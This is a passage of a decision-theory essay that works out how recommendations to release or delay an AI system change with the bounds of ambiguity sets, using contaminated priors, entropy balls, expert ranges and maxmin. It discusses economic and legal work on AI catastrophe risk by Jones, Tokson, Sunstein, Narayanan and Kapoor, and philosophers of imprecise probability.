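We cannot infer from an omission of this kind what whoever set the range believes, because nobody has judged the probability of a harm that nobody has thought of. Van Vuuren and colleagues, by contrast, left out the emissions of SSP5-8.5 after considering that future and judging it very unlikely. An analyst could reserve some probability for "something else", as a contaminated prior allows, but the government still would not know which safeguard to buy. As a partial remedy in the climate case, Lempert and colleagues suggest getting better at responding to extreme events, whatever one expects to happen. A government might similarly want to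 be able to withdraw an AI system quickly after its release. That would help against some unlisted harms, but not against one that does its damage before anyone notices.

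## How an AI policy conclusion changes with the bound

A government that can't agree on a bound can still ask at what size of the set the recommended option would change. That size is the reversal bound.

### Reversal bounds for release or delay

In the release example, delay costs 1 unit, a catastrophe costs 50, and the best estimate of its probability is 1%. Under a contaminated prior with no restriction on q, the worst expected cost of release is 0.5 + 49.5ε, which exceeds the cost of delay once ε passes 0.5/49.5, or about 1.01%. With an entropy ball, the choice switches to delay once the ball includes probabilities above 2%, which takes a radius of about 0.0039 nats. The table also covers the other kinds of set, and its last column repeats the calculation for a catastrophe that costs 25.

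| Kind of set | What the analyst chooses | Switch to delay, loss of 50 | Switch to delay, loss of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contaminated prior | ε | 1.01% | 3.03% |
| Entropy ball | η | 0.0039 nats | 0.026 nats |
| Range of expert estimates | Highest estimate | 2% | 4% |
| Belief and Plausibility, with evidence for and against in the ratio 1 to 99 | Ignorance, I | 1.01% | 3.03% |
| Pessimistic agent, with one model at 99% that predicts no harm and one at 1% that predicts catastrophe | β | 0.99 | 0.99 |
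| Scenario range | Which futures to list | When the list includes catastrophe | When the list includes catastrophe |

Halving the loss triples the reversal bound for ε and raises the bound for η more than sixfold. The last two rows don't change. Their sets contain a model or a future in which catastrophe is certain, so the government delays whenever the loss is greater than 1.

Given a range of expert estimates, the analyst can also calculate how costly a catastrophe must be to justify delay. Its cost must exceed the cost of delay divided by the highest estimate. If the highest estimate is 2%, the median that LEAP's experts gave for slow AI progress, the catastrophe must be more than 50 times as costly as delay. If it is 10%, their median for rapid progress, the catastrophe must be more than 10 times as costly. If it is 70%, as in the trimmed range of AI researchers' answers, a catastrophe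 1.5 times as costly as delay is enough.

Proposed values for these bounds fall on both sides of the reversal points. Sivaganesan's ε of 10% is about ten times the reversal bound. Among the error rates that Ord and colleagues collected, the estimated retraction rate of 0.1% to 1% would lead to release, and the 11% rate of flawed statistics would lead to delay. The error rate for hospital drug doses is 1–2%, a range that includes the reversal bound. For an entropy ball based on detection errors, with the threshold at 20%, the ceiling falls to 2% once there are about 400 comparable releases on record. The government therefore only has to agree on whether more than 400 past releases are comparable.

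These figures hold for maxmin. Under α-maxmin with α = 3/4, the reversal bound for ε rises from 1.01% to 1.35%. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (Dominitz and Manski, 2025) divides such decisions into two steps. The decision maker first discards any option that another option matches or beats in every possible state and beats in at least one. The second step is to choose among the remaining options, for which there are reasonable methods but no single best one. If we treat each probability in the set as a possible state, the first step rules out release only when the lowest probability is at least 2% and some probability in the set is higher. A contaminated prior centred on 1% always includes probabilities of 1% or less, so the first step cannot rule out release at any value of ε.

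Dominitz and Manski also repeat Manski's "Law of Decreasing Credibility", which holds that stronger assumptions make inferences less credible. A reversal bound shows how strong an assumption each recommendation requires. To recommend release under maxmin, the analyst must assume that ε is below 1.01%, and readers can decide whether they believe that. But Dominitz and Manski stress that the decision maker must specify the possible states in advance, so a reversal bound gives no protection against a harm that nobody listed.

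### When delay is also dangerous

Delay might also be unsafe, which the example has so far ignored. A less careful company could release a similar system in the meantime, or the delayed system might have helped to stop a pandemic. Suppose that delay carries a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe that also costs 50. The expected cost of delay is then 1 + 0.1 = 1.1, while the expected cost of release is still 0.5.

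If the analyst doubts only the estimate for release, delay is better when 0.5 + 49.5ε is greater than 1.1, that is, when ε is above about 1.21%. The extra risk barely changes the reversal bound.

Now suppose she doubts both estimates to the same degree. The worst outcome of delay costs 51, since the government pays for the delay and then suffers the catastrophe. The worst expected costs are:

- release: 0.5 + 49.5ε
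- delay: 1.1 + 49.9ε

If the same ε applies to both options, release costs less than delay at every ε from 0 to 100%. At an ε of 5%, release costs 2.975 and delay costs 3.595, so the government releases. If it trusts the 0.2% figure for delay and applies the 5% only to release, delay costs 1.1 and the government delays.

If the analyst gives the two estimates different contamination fractions, delay is the better choice only when the fraction for release is at least 1.2 percentage points higher than the fraction for delay. The overall level of the fractions hardly matters. A government that raises both from 1% to 10% is far less sure of its models but has no more reason to delay.

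An analyst who contaminates her whole model doubts both estimates, because q can put the free probability on either catastrophe. To doubt only the estimate for release, she must also require every q to agree with the reference model about the risk of delay. She could defend this requirement if delay meant carrying on as before, with a long record to learn from. It would be much harder to defend if rivals were building similar systems, since the risk of delay would then depend on the same poorly understood technology.

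Entropy balls give a different answer, though. The table shows when delay wins for each choice of set and of estimates to doubt.

| Estimates in doubt | Contaminated prior | Entropy ball |
|---|---|---|
| Release only | ε above 1.21% | η above 0.0054 nats |
| Release and delay | Never | η between 0.022 and about 6 nats |

Contamination adds nearly the same amount to both risks, so the cost of delay continues to decide the matter. An entropy ball tends to raise a larger risk by more percentage points than a smaller one. At a radius of 0.026 nats, the risk of release can rise from 1% to 4%, and the risk of delay from 0.2% to only 1.9%. The gap between them is then just over 2 percentage points, which is enough to justify paying 1 unit for delay. (Near 6 nats, both catastrophes become almost certain in the worst case, and release wins again because it avoids the cost of delay.)

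An analyst who doubts both estimates equally therefore still has to specify what "equally" means. If the concern is that each model is equally likely to be missing something, contamination is the suitable choice, and it favours release. An entropy ball is suitable when the models are sound but their figures are rough, and at a moderate radius it favours delay.

### Economic models that vary their own bounds

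Two recent economic models of AI risk include results for different probabilities of extinction. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumes that companies will build advanced AI and asks how much of national income society should spend each year to make it safer. The best amount depends on the probability of extinction without safety spending, the share of that probability that spending can remove, how effective the spending is, and the value people place on their remaining lives.

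Jones assumes a baseline extinction risk of 1% over about a decade. Spending a full year's income would remove a quarter of that risk, and no amount of spending could remove more than half. The best amount to spend is then 15.8% of income a year, even if the welfare of future generations is given no weight. If the risk is 0.5%, the best amount falls to 8.3%. Solving Jones's equation for the risk at which the best amount reaches zero gives a reversal bound of about 0.24%, with everything else at its baseline value.

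Jones then draws the extinction risk at random from a range of 0% to 2%, with every value equally likely, and varies most of the other inputs too. The resulting spending averages over 8% of income. A planner who used maxmin on the same range of risks would plan for 2% and, with the other inputs at their baseline values, spend about 23%. Jones calls the range "relatively conservative", and its upper bound is well below the 5% median from the survey of AI researchers that Jones cites. A low upper bound makes sense here because it works against the conclusion, and if 2% is enough to justify heavy spending, readers who believe in a higher bound have no reason to object.

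These variations support only a loose conclusion. Jones told Stanford GSB (2026) that he couldn't give the exact right amount to spend, only that it was "way bigger than anything we're spending now". But in some cases the model justifies no spending, mainly when the risk is low and safety measures are ineffective.

Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, study whether to build the technology in the first place. They consider "transformative AI", which could do every economically valuable task better than people. Without it, consumption grows by 1.75% a year. With it, there is a probability p that the AI is misaligned and everyone dies at once, and otherwise consumption grows by, say, 30% a year. If W₀ is total welfare without the AI and W₁ is total welfare with a safe one, a planner should build it only if

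p < 1 − W₀/W₁

In the main case, this comes to 0.28%. Such explosive growth adds very little to welfare because the planner sees sharply diminishing returns to wealth. The coefficient of relative risk aversion, θ, determines how sharply they diminish. There is a ceiling on how good any level of consumption can be only when θ is above 1, and people today are already fairly close to that ceiling. The figures below assume 30% growth and a 3% discount rate.

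| θ | Highest acceptable probability of extinction |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.001% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% |
| 1 | 45% |
| 0.7 | Anything short of certainty |

By comparison, changing the growth rate from 5% to 40% with θ at 1.5 only moves the limit from 0.11% to 0.30%.

Whether the choice of expert group changes the decision therefore depends on θ. With θ at 1.5, the planner builds the AI if she believes the sceptics in the 2023 study, whose median estimate was 0.12%, but not if she believes the concerned group, whose median estimate was 20%. With θ at 1 she builds it whichever group she believes, and with θ at 2 she never builds it. Growiec and Prettner prefer 1.5 because most estimates of individuals' risk aversion are above 1, but they warn that people's attitudes to ordinary risks may be a poor guide to how much extinction risk humanity should accept.

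The comparison is also one-sided, because it assumes that the world without an AI takeover faces no existential risk from AI. If that world faced a 0.2% chance of immediate extinction that safe AI would prevent, the planner would accept a risk of up to about 0.48% from building the AI, rather than 0.28%.

The bound is less visible in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026), which identifies "no-regret" measures for AI emergencies by counting the scenarios in which each measure passes a set of tests. The paper leaves the scenarios unweighted to find measures that are robust across futures, but counting them gives each the same weight. The result therefore depends, as it did with the IPCC's 40 scenarios, on how the analyst divides the futures. Suppose measure X helps in six of ten scenarios and measure Y in five. If the analyst splits two of the scenarios in which only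 Y helps into two versions each, Y helps in seven of twelve scenarios and X in six. The reversal bound is two extra scenarios, which the analyst can add without any new information about AI.

### Tokson's case for regulation

In *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* (2024), the law professor Matthew Tokson argues for using maxmin to regulate AI. He supports the rule whenever a new technology creates a "nontrivial" but uncertain risk of catastrophe. As evidence that AI creates such a risk, he cites a survey in which most experts gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or something equivalent.

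The word "nontrivial" sets the bound. It determines whether catastrophe goes on the list of futures, and once catastrophe is on the list, its probability no longer affects the maxmin choice. In the release example, a government that averages costs already delays whenever the probability is above 2%, so Tokson's rule changes its choice only for nontrivial risks below 2%. If "nontrivial" starts at 0.1%, the government also delays for risks between 0.1% and 2%, whereas starting at 2% leaves its choices unchanged.

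At the 10% probability that Tokson cites, release has an expected cost of 5, so the government delays even without maxmin. This strengthens the case for regulation in one way, since it doesn't depend on a controversial rule, but it also opens the case to ordinary objections about the numbers. The argument fails if a catastrophe is less than ten times as costly as the regulation, or if the true probability is below 2%.

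Tokson suggests estimating the probability by multiplying the chances that researchers build AI more capable than humans, that it is misaligned, and that this leads to extinction. With invented chances of 50%, 40% and 50%, the product is 10%. If each is too high by a factor of 1.7, the correct product is about 2%. Errors that large are easy to imagine when each estimate rests on loose analogies, such as the fate of species displaced by humans. The estimates could also be too low.

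Even the claim about "most experts" depends on how the question is worded. In Grace and colleagues' survey, 51% of researchers answered at least 10% to one question, and 47% did to another. A regulator who counted a risk as nontrivial only when a majority of experts put it at 10% or more would regulate AI based on the first question but not the second.

Tokson allows that regulation could be unjustified if the benefits of the innovation it prevents "likely outweigh" the harms. This concession is sensible, but it isn't maxmin, because policymakers have to compare likelihoods to apply it. The appeal to uncertainty was supposed to make that comparison unnecessary.

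The reversal bound also depends on how large a loss the regulation imposes, and Tokson's main example is much milder than a delay. He supports basic safety requirements like those in California's proposed SB 1047. Suppose such rules impose a loss of 0.05 units and remove a fifth of the risk. They are worth having if 50 × p × 0.2 is greater than 0.05, so p only has to be above 0.5%. A government with a single best estimate of 1% would adopt these rules and still release the system.

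### Sunstein and the absence of probabilities

Tokson relies on a rough probability, but the legal scholar Cass Sunstein has considered what regulators should do under Knightian uncertainty, where they can list the outcomes but can't assign probabilities to them. In *Catastrophic uncertainty and regulatory impact analysis*, Farber (2022) describes three versions of a precautionary principle that Sunstein has proposed for catastrophes. Under the weakest, regulators only have to take very unlikely catastrophes into account. The next adds a margin of safety, like an insurance premium, whose size depends on its cost. The strongest involves "selecting the worst-case scenario and attempting to eliminate it". According to Farber, Sunstein has since endorsed maxmin for some catastrophic risks, with limits to keep it sensible.

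In the release example, the insurance version leads to delay if the government is willing to accept a loss from delay twice as large as the expected loss from release, because those losses are 1 and 0.5. This version needs a probability to calculate the expected loss. The strongest version uses no probability, so its ambiguity set runs from 0% to 100%, and the government delays unless the loss from delay is more than 50. Evidence about likelihood can reverse that decision only if it is good enough to end the Knightian uncertainty.

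The policy conclusion therefore depends heavily on whether the uncertainty is complete. If regulators know only that the chance of harm is between 1% and 5%, the worst expected loss from release is 2.5 units, so they should release when delay would lose more than that. A delay that loses 10 units is justified under complete uncertainty but not under the 5% ceiling. Assuming that nothing is known about the probability, rather than that it is at most 5%, raises the largest acceptable loss from delay twentyfold, from 2.5 to 50 units.

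Farber prefers α-maxmin for cases like this and suggests that officials ask what the best and worst cases plausible enough to consider are, and how pessimistic to be in weighing the two. Farber values the simplicity of these questions, which politicians and the public can understand.

When the set runs from 0% to 100%, the third question amounts to asking for a probability of catastrophe, because the pessimism weight α plays the same role in the calculation. The loss is 0 in the best case and 50 in the worst, so delay is better when 50α is greater than 1, which means α is above 2%. An official who sets α at 50% to be even-handed may not intend a forecast, but she acts as if the chance of catastrophe were 50%.

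The conclusion also depends on the best case. If a safe release would bring a benefit worth 100 units, α-maxmin favors delay only when α is above about 67%. This is consistent with Farber's remark that a very good best case makes α-maxmin more neutral towards uncertainty. Advocates of a technology therefore have a reason to describe its best case as generously as possible, just as critics have a reason to make its worst case look worse.

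### Policies that hold up across estimates

Tokson was replying to Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They argue that nobody has a sound basis for such probabilities, because there are no comparable past events, no reliable theory, and no way to check forecasters' skill at predicting something so rare. To illustrate the last point, they imagine two forecasters who are equally good except that one never gives a probability below 1%. Telling them apart would take about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule and about a trillion under another.

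If they are right, the 1% in the release example could be far too high. How much this matters depends on the kind of set. Suppose the reference probability should have been 0.01%. The reversal bound for ε rises from 1.01% to 1.99%, so a hundredfold error in the estimate less than doubles it. The reversal bound for η rises from 0.0039 to 0.086 nats, or about 22 times. Their criticism therefore seriously weakens an argument for delay that starts from an expert's number and allows for some error around it, but has little effect on one that starts from the possibility that the whole analysis is wrong.

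Narayanan and Kapoor still support government action, but they want policies that are "compatible with a range of possible estimates of AI risk" and helpful on balance even if the risk is negligible. The second condition means judging a policy at the bottom of the range. In the release example, delay causes a loss of 1 and has no benefit when the risk is zero, so it fails even if the top of the range is 100%. The conclusion would reverse only if the lowest credible estimate rose above 2%, and the superforecasters' median estimate for extinction in the 2022 tournament was 0.38%, far below that.

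A reader commenting on the essay asks why policies shouldn't also have to help if the risk is high. Release fails that test because it has an expected cost of 6 at 12%, the upper quartile of the AI experts' estimates of extinction in the same tournament. Neither option passes at both ends of the range, so the government needs a default. Narayanan and Kapoor defend their default on political grounds, arguing that a state should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, so those who want restrictions have to justify their probabilities. A person could accept this and still think that catastrophe is fairly likely. Tokson replies that this principle would invalidate a huge number of existing laws.

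They also claim that restricting AI development is "likely to increase" existential risk. The same reader points out that this is hard to reconcile with their view that nobody can estimate such risks reliably. The claim compares two probabilities, both of events without precedent.

Narayanan and Kapoor could reject delay without claiming that restriction increases risk. In the two-sided example, delay has the lower estimated risk, 0.2% against 1%, but release is still the better choice at every ε if both estimates are equally open to contamination. This seems to be a better argument for them than the one they give, since it uses the unreliability of the estimates as a premise. It would not persuade someone who thinks the risks of delay are much better understood than those of release, or who represents doubt about the estimates with an entropy ball of moderate size.

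## Whether drawing a bound is a judgment of probability

A small change in a bound can reverse a recommendation about AI, so readers will want to know what the author claimed by choosing that bound. She might have claimed that she based it on evidence about likelihood, that the chance of catastrophe lies within it, or that one particular probability is correct. The six kinds of bound support these claims to different degrees.

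### Six bounds compared

| Kind of bound | Who draws it | On what grounds | In what unit | What happens to whatever is left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contaminated prior | Analyst | Possible error in the reference model, sometimes estimated from past errors | Share of probability (ε) | It has no effect on the choice |
| Entropy ball | Analyst | Which alternatives the data could not reliably rule out | Nats (η) | It has no effect, and neither does any event with zero probability in the reference model |
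| Posterior cut-off | Designer picks a threshold, agent applies it | The agent's probabilities for its models | Probability (β or α) | A model can return if evidence makes it more probable |
| Range of expert estimates | Whoever picks the panel, the question and the trimming rule | Experts' answers | Probability of catastrophe | A trimmed answer counts only as lying beyond the bound |
| Belief and Plausibility | Experts, and the analyst who combines their answers | Strength of the evidence for and against | Share of support | Evidence against a catastrophe lowers the top, while ignorance stays inside |
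| Scenario range | Modelling team or forecasters | Plausibility, purpose and available models | Tonnes of CO2, or AI capabilities | Nobody analyses it, so it cannot affect the policy |

The posterior cut-off is the only one of the six kinds of bound that keeps or drops models according to a probability, so its probability judgment is explicit. Showing that the other five also involve one requires an argument.

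New evidence can move all six bounds. But they also move when nobody has learned anything new about the danger, such as when a programmer splits a model into variants, an analyst invites more experts, or climate scientists change the purpose of their top scenario. Readers therefore need to know why a bound moved before concluding that its author changed her mind about likelihood.

### The bound as a betting rate

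The statistician Peter Walley, who developed a general theory of imprecise probabilities, defined the lower end of a range as the most a person would pay for a ticket that pays $1 if the event happens, and the upper end as the least she would sell one for. If having a belief means being ready to bet, an analyst's range is a belief by definition, and she can't set the upper bound at 2.1% while denying that she thinks the chance is at most 2.1%.

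But people also refuse bets for reasons other than imprecise beliefs. Carr (2019), in *Imprecise evidence without imprecise credences*, points out that a gap between buying and selling prices indicates an imprecise belief only on certain assumptions, such as that people with precise beliefs always bet by expected value. Someone who is sure that the chance is 1% might still refuse to sell at 1.5 cents because she suspects that the buyer knows more than she does. DiGiovanni (2025), in *Should you go with your best guess?*, treats betting odds as hypothetical decisions that people make in response to their beliefs, so the odds are not the beliefs themselves.

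Catastrophes make betting rates even less informative. A ticket that pays out after human extinction is worthless to its holder, and its seller never has to pay. An analyst who expected extinction would still sell the ticket for a tenth of a cent, so we couldn't infer from her price how likely she thinks extinction is.

In *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, Elga (2010) uses bets to argue that a perfectly rational person has single probabilities rather than ranges. Suppose your probability for rain tomorrow runs from 10% to 80%. Someone offers you Bet A, which loses $10 if it rains and wins $15 if it doesn't, and immediately afterwards offers you Bet B, which wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it doesn't. Taking both guarantees you $5. But under maxmin, Bet A alone is worth −$5 (at 80%) and Bet B alone is worth −$7.50 (at 10%). If you judge the bets one at a time, you turn down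 both and give up a certain $5.

If Elga is right, a perfectly rational analyst would use a single number instead of a range. But someone who follows maxmin can avoid the loss by planning ahead. Taking both bets pays $5 under every prior, and no other plan does better than $0 in the worst case, so she takes both. This may be why Carr says that maxmin is not open to Elga's objection, although Elga lists it among the rules that permit refusing both bets. Carr objects instead that maxmin sometimes requires people to turn down free information.

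Elga also considers a rule that values every bet at the midpoint of the range. If your range for rain is 10% to 80%, you would pay exactly $45 for a ticket worth $100 if it rains. You would no longer miss the sure gain, but you would bet like someone who gives rain a probability of 45%. It is hard to see how evidence too vague to support a probability of exactly 45% could support a price of exactly $45.

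### Is a range less arbitrary than a number?

People use ranges because a single number seems more precise than the evidence justifies. In an example of Elga's that Carr also uses, a stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and another tube of toothpaste out of a bag. Nothing here favours a 44% chance that toothpaste comes next over a 78% chance. Carr's other example, from the philosopher James Joyce, is a coin from a factory that makes coins of every bias. If you spread your probability evenly over the possible biases, you must think that fewer than 17 heads in 100 tosses is very slightly more likely than rolling a one with a fair die (17/101 against 1/6). Joyce doubts that anyone's evidence justifies such a specific opinion.

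Carr replies that the same complaint applies to ranges. If no evidence singles out one probability of toothpaste, none favors a range of 20% to 80% over one of 20% to 80.001%.

Carr considers several ways for a defender of ranges to respond:

- She could say that many different ranges are reasonable. But then someone else could say that many different single numbers are reasonable, and the original argument against single numbers is gone.
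- She could insist on a range from 0% to 100% whenever the true chance is unknown. But people hardly ever know a true chance, so they would have to hold this range about nearly everything.
- She could let the edge of the range fade by giving priors near the edge less weight than those in the middle.

Carr finds the fading edge the most natural response but argues that it turns the range back into a single number. The weights are the person's credences about which probabilities the evidence supports, and the person can use them to average those probabilities. Suppose the government gives a weight of 20% to a catastrophe probability of 0.5%, 60% to 1%, and 20% to 2.1%. The average is 1.12%, so release has an expected loss of 0.56 and the government releases. Maxmin over the same three priors recommends delay.

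Carr doesn't claim to have ruled out every other defence of ranges. Carr's own view allows people to keep a precise credence while being unsure whether it is the rational one. It deliberately leaves open which credence they should have, so it doesn't help a government find the right number.

According to Carr, Walley more or less conceded the point about arbitrariness. He generally treated a range as an incomplete description of someone's beliefs, so its width could depend on how thoroughly an interviewer had questioned that person. For example, an analyst who stops at 2.1% because she has run out of time for interviews has not judged 2.2% to be unreasonable. But Walley acknowledged that a range meant to describe someone's beliefs completely requires "the same kind of precise discriminations as the Bayesian theory".

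DiGiovanni accepts that the ends of a range are arbitrary and thinks they are also vague. In his example, someone is judging whether a pause in AI development would reduce existential risk, and it may be unclear whether 42%, 45% or 50% belongs in her range. But he argues that a range is less arbitrary than a single number, and that having to make some arbitrary choices is no reason to make all of them arbitrarily. He also rejects the averaging step, because a person who can't say how to weigh the considerations for and against a pause usually can't say how to weigh the priors either, and an average would hide that.

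Whether this defence helps a government depends on its decision rule. DiGiovanni favours maximality, a version of the unanimity rule. If the range runs from 0.1% to 20%, maximality doesn't rank release and delay, even if both ends are wrong by a factor of five. The arbitrary ends don't affect the result here, but the government gets no recommendation. Under maxmin, the recommendation depends entirely on the top of the range, so the government relies on one arbitrary number just as it would with a single prior.

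Defenders of precise numbers can point to superforecasters, whose exact forecasts of political events do better than chance. *Should you go with your best guess?* argues that this record doesn't show that each extra decimal place is informative, especially for rare events in the far future. A difference in the third decimal place, between 0.019 and 0.021, is enough to reverse the release decision.

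### When one prior at the edge has a veto

In August 2026, the Effective Altruism Forum published entries to a competition for critiques of DiGiovanni's work on decisions with indeterminate beliefs. One entrant accepted the case for ranges but objected to maximality. Under that rule, a single prior near the edge of the range can block a verdict that all the others support, even though DiGiovanni admits that nobody can say exactly where the edge is. The entrant proposed ignoring a small margin at each end.

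Suppose the government's range is 0.5% to 2.1%. Maximality rules out neither release nor delay, because delay is cheaper at the very top of the range. If the government ignores the outermost 0.2 percentage points at each end, the range becomes 0.7% to 1.9%, and release is cheaper throughout. But if the range had originally ended at 2.3%, the trimmed range would end at 2.1%, and maximality would again rule out neither option.

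The author concedes that the size of the margin is arbitrary but considers it less arbitrary than trimming nothing. That seems too generous, because the verdict still changes just as abruptly, only at 2.2% instead of 2.0%. The proposal is more useful when the outlying prior is isolated, for example when the chance of catastrophe is 0.1% under ninety-nine priors and 2.1% under one. Even then, to ignore the outlier rather than one of the others, the government has to think the outlier is less plausible.

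Vinding (2026), in *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification*, suggests that verdicts should change gradually because plausibility does. He argues that since people can tell plausible priors from implausible ones, it would be surprising if they could make only that one distinction. One of his examples of a gradual measure is the difference between the midpoints of two options' expected-value ranges, divided by the sum of the ranges' half-widths.

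With a range of 0.5% to 1.9%, release costs between 0.25 and 0.95, so the midpoint is 0.60 and half the width is 0.35. Delay always costs 1, which is 0.40 above the midpoint, so the measure favours release by 0.40/0.35, or 1.14. If the top of the range rises to 2.1%, it favours release by 0.35/0.40, or 0.88. The case for release weakens but doesn't suddenly disappear. But the measure favours release whenever the midpoint of the probability range is below 2%, so a government that follows it makes the same choice as one that puts the chance of catastrophe at that midpoint, which is 1.3% when the top is 2.1%. This is the midpoint rule that Elga criticised, and it brings back the single number that ranges were meant to avoid.

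A commenter on Vinding's essay denies that anyone draws a boundary. On this view, one discards a prior if another available prior is more plausible, and keeps several only when none of them is more plausible than the rest. That would remove the arbitrary boundary, but also most of the ambiguity sets in the release example. If the government finds 1% more plausible than 2.1%, it should discard 2.1%, and if it finds 1% more plausible than every alternative, only 1% remains.

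Jesse Clifton, one of the competition's judges, found Vinding's idea of graded preferences new and interesting but thought that the boundaries of real people's sets are "hopelessly fuzzy" (Aldred and Tremlett 2026, *Results*). If so, a government may be unable to say even to what degree one option is better than another.

### Bounds that come from known facts

Ellsberg's urn, which holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportion, seems to show that a bound need not involve any judgment of likelihood. The chance of drawing a black ball is between 0 and 2/3, which follows from the number of balls. A person who reports this range has said nothing about which mixtures of black and yellow are likely.

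Ellsberg did not think that people exclude only the distributions that the count of balls rules out. *A more robust definition of multiple priors* (Ghirardato and Siniscalchi, 2009) quotes a passage in which he starts with all possible distributions and narrows them to those that still seem "reasonable", meaning those that a person's information doesn't let her confidently rule out. The count explains why she excludes a 90% chance of black. If she also excludes an urn with no black balls and uses a range of 1/6 to 1/2, she must have some other reason.

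For AI, one candidate to replace the count is the rule that a catastrophe can't be more likely than any step it requires. Suppose the release could cause a catastrophe only if someone stole a copy of the system, and we estimated from similar companies' records that the chance of theft was 1.5%. The chance of catastrophe would then be at most 1.5%, and the expected loss from release at most 0.75. The government could go ahead without judging what a thief would do with the system.

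But this ceiling assumes that theft is the only route to catastrophe and that this system is no more tempting to thieves than the earlier ones. The records can't establish either assumption. If the analyst allows a 1% chance that there is another route, and assumes that catastrophe would then be certain, the ceiling rises to 0.99 × 1.5% + 1%, or about 2.5%, and the government delays. The person looking at Ellsberg's urn doesn't have this problem because she knows that every ball is red, black or yellow.

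### Belief or caution?

A high ceiling can mean that an analyst takes high probabilities seriously, or that she is very cautious about probabilities she considers unlikely. In the release decision, maxmin with a range of 0% to 5% puts the loss from release at 2.5. So does α-maxmin with a range of 0% to 10% and equal weight on the two ends. The government delays in both cases, so we can't tell from its decision whether it considers an 8% chance of catastrophe possible.

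A different decision could distinguish a government that uses maxmin with a range of 0% to 5% from one that gives equal weight to 0% and 10%. Suppose each can buy a bunker that is useful only after a catastrophe. The first government treats the bunker as worthless, because the worst case for that purchase is a 0% chance of catastrophe. The second values the bunker as if the chance of needing it were 5%.

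Other pairs of range and decision rule make the same choice in every decision that depends only on whether a catastrophe happens. If a government uses α-maxmin on a range of 0% to 10%, with three-quarters of the weight on the worst end, it acts as if the chance were 7.5% when a catastrophe would make an option worse and 2.5% when it would make the option better. Maxmin over a range of 2.5% to 7.5% gives the same two probabilities, just as two different sets fitted the same bets on Siniscalchi's urn.

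Siniscalchi responds by defining a prior as "plausible" if a person chooses among some group of options as if she held that prior, and no other prior fits those choices. In this example, 2.5% and 7.5% are both plausible priors, whichever description of the government is correct. Ghirardato, Maccheroni and Marinacci (2002), in *Differentiating Ambiguity and Ambiguity Attitude*, also derive a set of priors from a person's preferences, and they argue that it represents the ambiguity she perceives. For this government, their set would run from 2.5% to 7.5%. If the government had actually started with a range of 0% to 10%, the derived set would leave out half of that range.

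Nehring (2009), in *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity*, argues that formal inference can't take us from behaviour alone to something behind it. Ghirardato and Siniscalchi claim only that the priors they derive matter for behaviour, not that they have found a person's true beliefs.

Their example shows why the limit is sensible. Ann and Bob can invest in an asset that returns $1.20 per dollar in a good state and 90 cents in a bad one. Both believe the chance of the good state is either 75% or 25%, with each figure equally likely to be right. The only difference is that Bob is more averse to not knowing which figure is right. Ann saves 78% of her wealth and Bob saves 52%. The set derived from Ann's preferences runs from 30% to 70%, while Bob's runs from about 27% to 73%, and it is wider only because of his greater aversion.

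Gajdos and colleagues separate information from caution by making both explicit. In one version of their model, a person starts with a set of distributions that she knows contains the true one. She then shrinks the set towards its centre, and the more she dislikes imprecision, the less she shrinks it. If the set puts an event's probability between 0% and 10%, a person who doesn't mind imprecision uses only the midpoint, 5%. Someone halfway between that and full caution uses 2.5% to 7.5%, and a fully cautious person uses the whole range. An analyst who published both the original range and the degree of caution would let readers accept one and disagree with the other.

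The formula is the same as for a contaminated prior, with the centre of the set as the reference model, but here the free share, ε, measures caution instead of doubt. The same table of ε values could therefore mean different things in two reports.

Someone who thinks that bounds are beliefs can reply that caution only moves the judgment to the choice of range. Somebody still has to supply the range of 0% to 10%. Gajdos and colleagues assume that the person already has it, but for an AI catastrophe there is no such range to start from. If the analyst falls back on 0% to 100%, even someone who doesn't mind imprecision will use the midpoint and act as if the chance of catastrophe were 50%.

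### Ceilings that can't all be probabilities

The ceilings for rival dangers can add up to more than 100%, so a ceiling is not simply the probability that its author believes. Nehring shows how this can happen with a version of Pascal's wager, in which Blaise thinks any probability of God's existence from 0% to 10% is reasonable. With the payoffs Nehring gives him, a religious life is better if the probability is above 5%, so if he chooses it, he acts as if the probability were at least 5%.

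Suppose there are more than 20 rival gods, each demanding exclusive devotion, and Blaise has no more evidence for one than for another. If he follows any of them, he acts as if that god had a probability of at least 5%. By symmetry, he would have to give each of the others at least 5% too, and the total would be over 100%. Nehring's Blaise concludes that he has no good grounds for choosing any of the faiths.

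A regulator could get into the same position with AI. Suppose the first AI catastrophe could happen in 25 ways, and she can't rule out a 5% chance for any of them. A catastrophe would cause a loss of 50 units. A safeguard costs 1 unit and blocks one route, so at the 5% ceiling it prevents an expected loss of 2.5 units, and each safeguard seems worth buying. But suppose she also thinks the total chance of a catastrophe is at most 20%. All 25 safeguards together cost 25 units and prevent an expected loss of at most 10, whichever prior in her set is correct.

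Her ceilings are consistent, because a prior that gives 5% to one route can give much less to the others. They would be inconsistent only if we read them as 25 probabilities, which would sum to 125%. She should therefore apply maxmin to the whole plan and not report each 5% as her estimate.

### Confidence that depends on the stakes

In some models, the bound depends on how much a person trusts her evidence. In Peter Gärdenfors and Nils-Eric Sahlin's model, as Elga summarises it, each prior has a number for its "epistemic reliability". The decision maker keeps the priors that are reliable enough and applies maxmin to them. In a related approach by the economist Brian Hill, a person demands more confidence when more is at stake, and so uses a wider set.

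Suppose the government is fairly confident that the chance of catastrophe is between 0.5% and 1.5%, but very confident only that it is between 0.2% and 3%. If a catastrophe would cause a loss of 30 units, the government accepts the narrower range. The expected loss from release is then at most 0.45 units, and the government goes ahead. If a catastrophe would cause a loss of 50 units, the government insists on the wider range, which doubles the upper bound on the probability without any new evidence about AI. The expected loss could now be as high as 1.5 units, so the government delays, although the narrower range would have given a maximum of only 0.75 units.

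A person who sees only the 3% can't tell how much of it reflects the evidence. Ranking the two ranges by confidence requires judging the evidence, but how much confidence to require for a release depends on a judgment of how bad a mistake would be. The penalty version of an entropy ball also makes the worst case depend on the stakes, but the choices it recommends are consistent with those of a government that fully trusts its reference model, whereas the government here doubts its narrower range.

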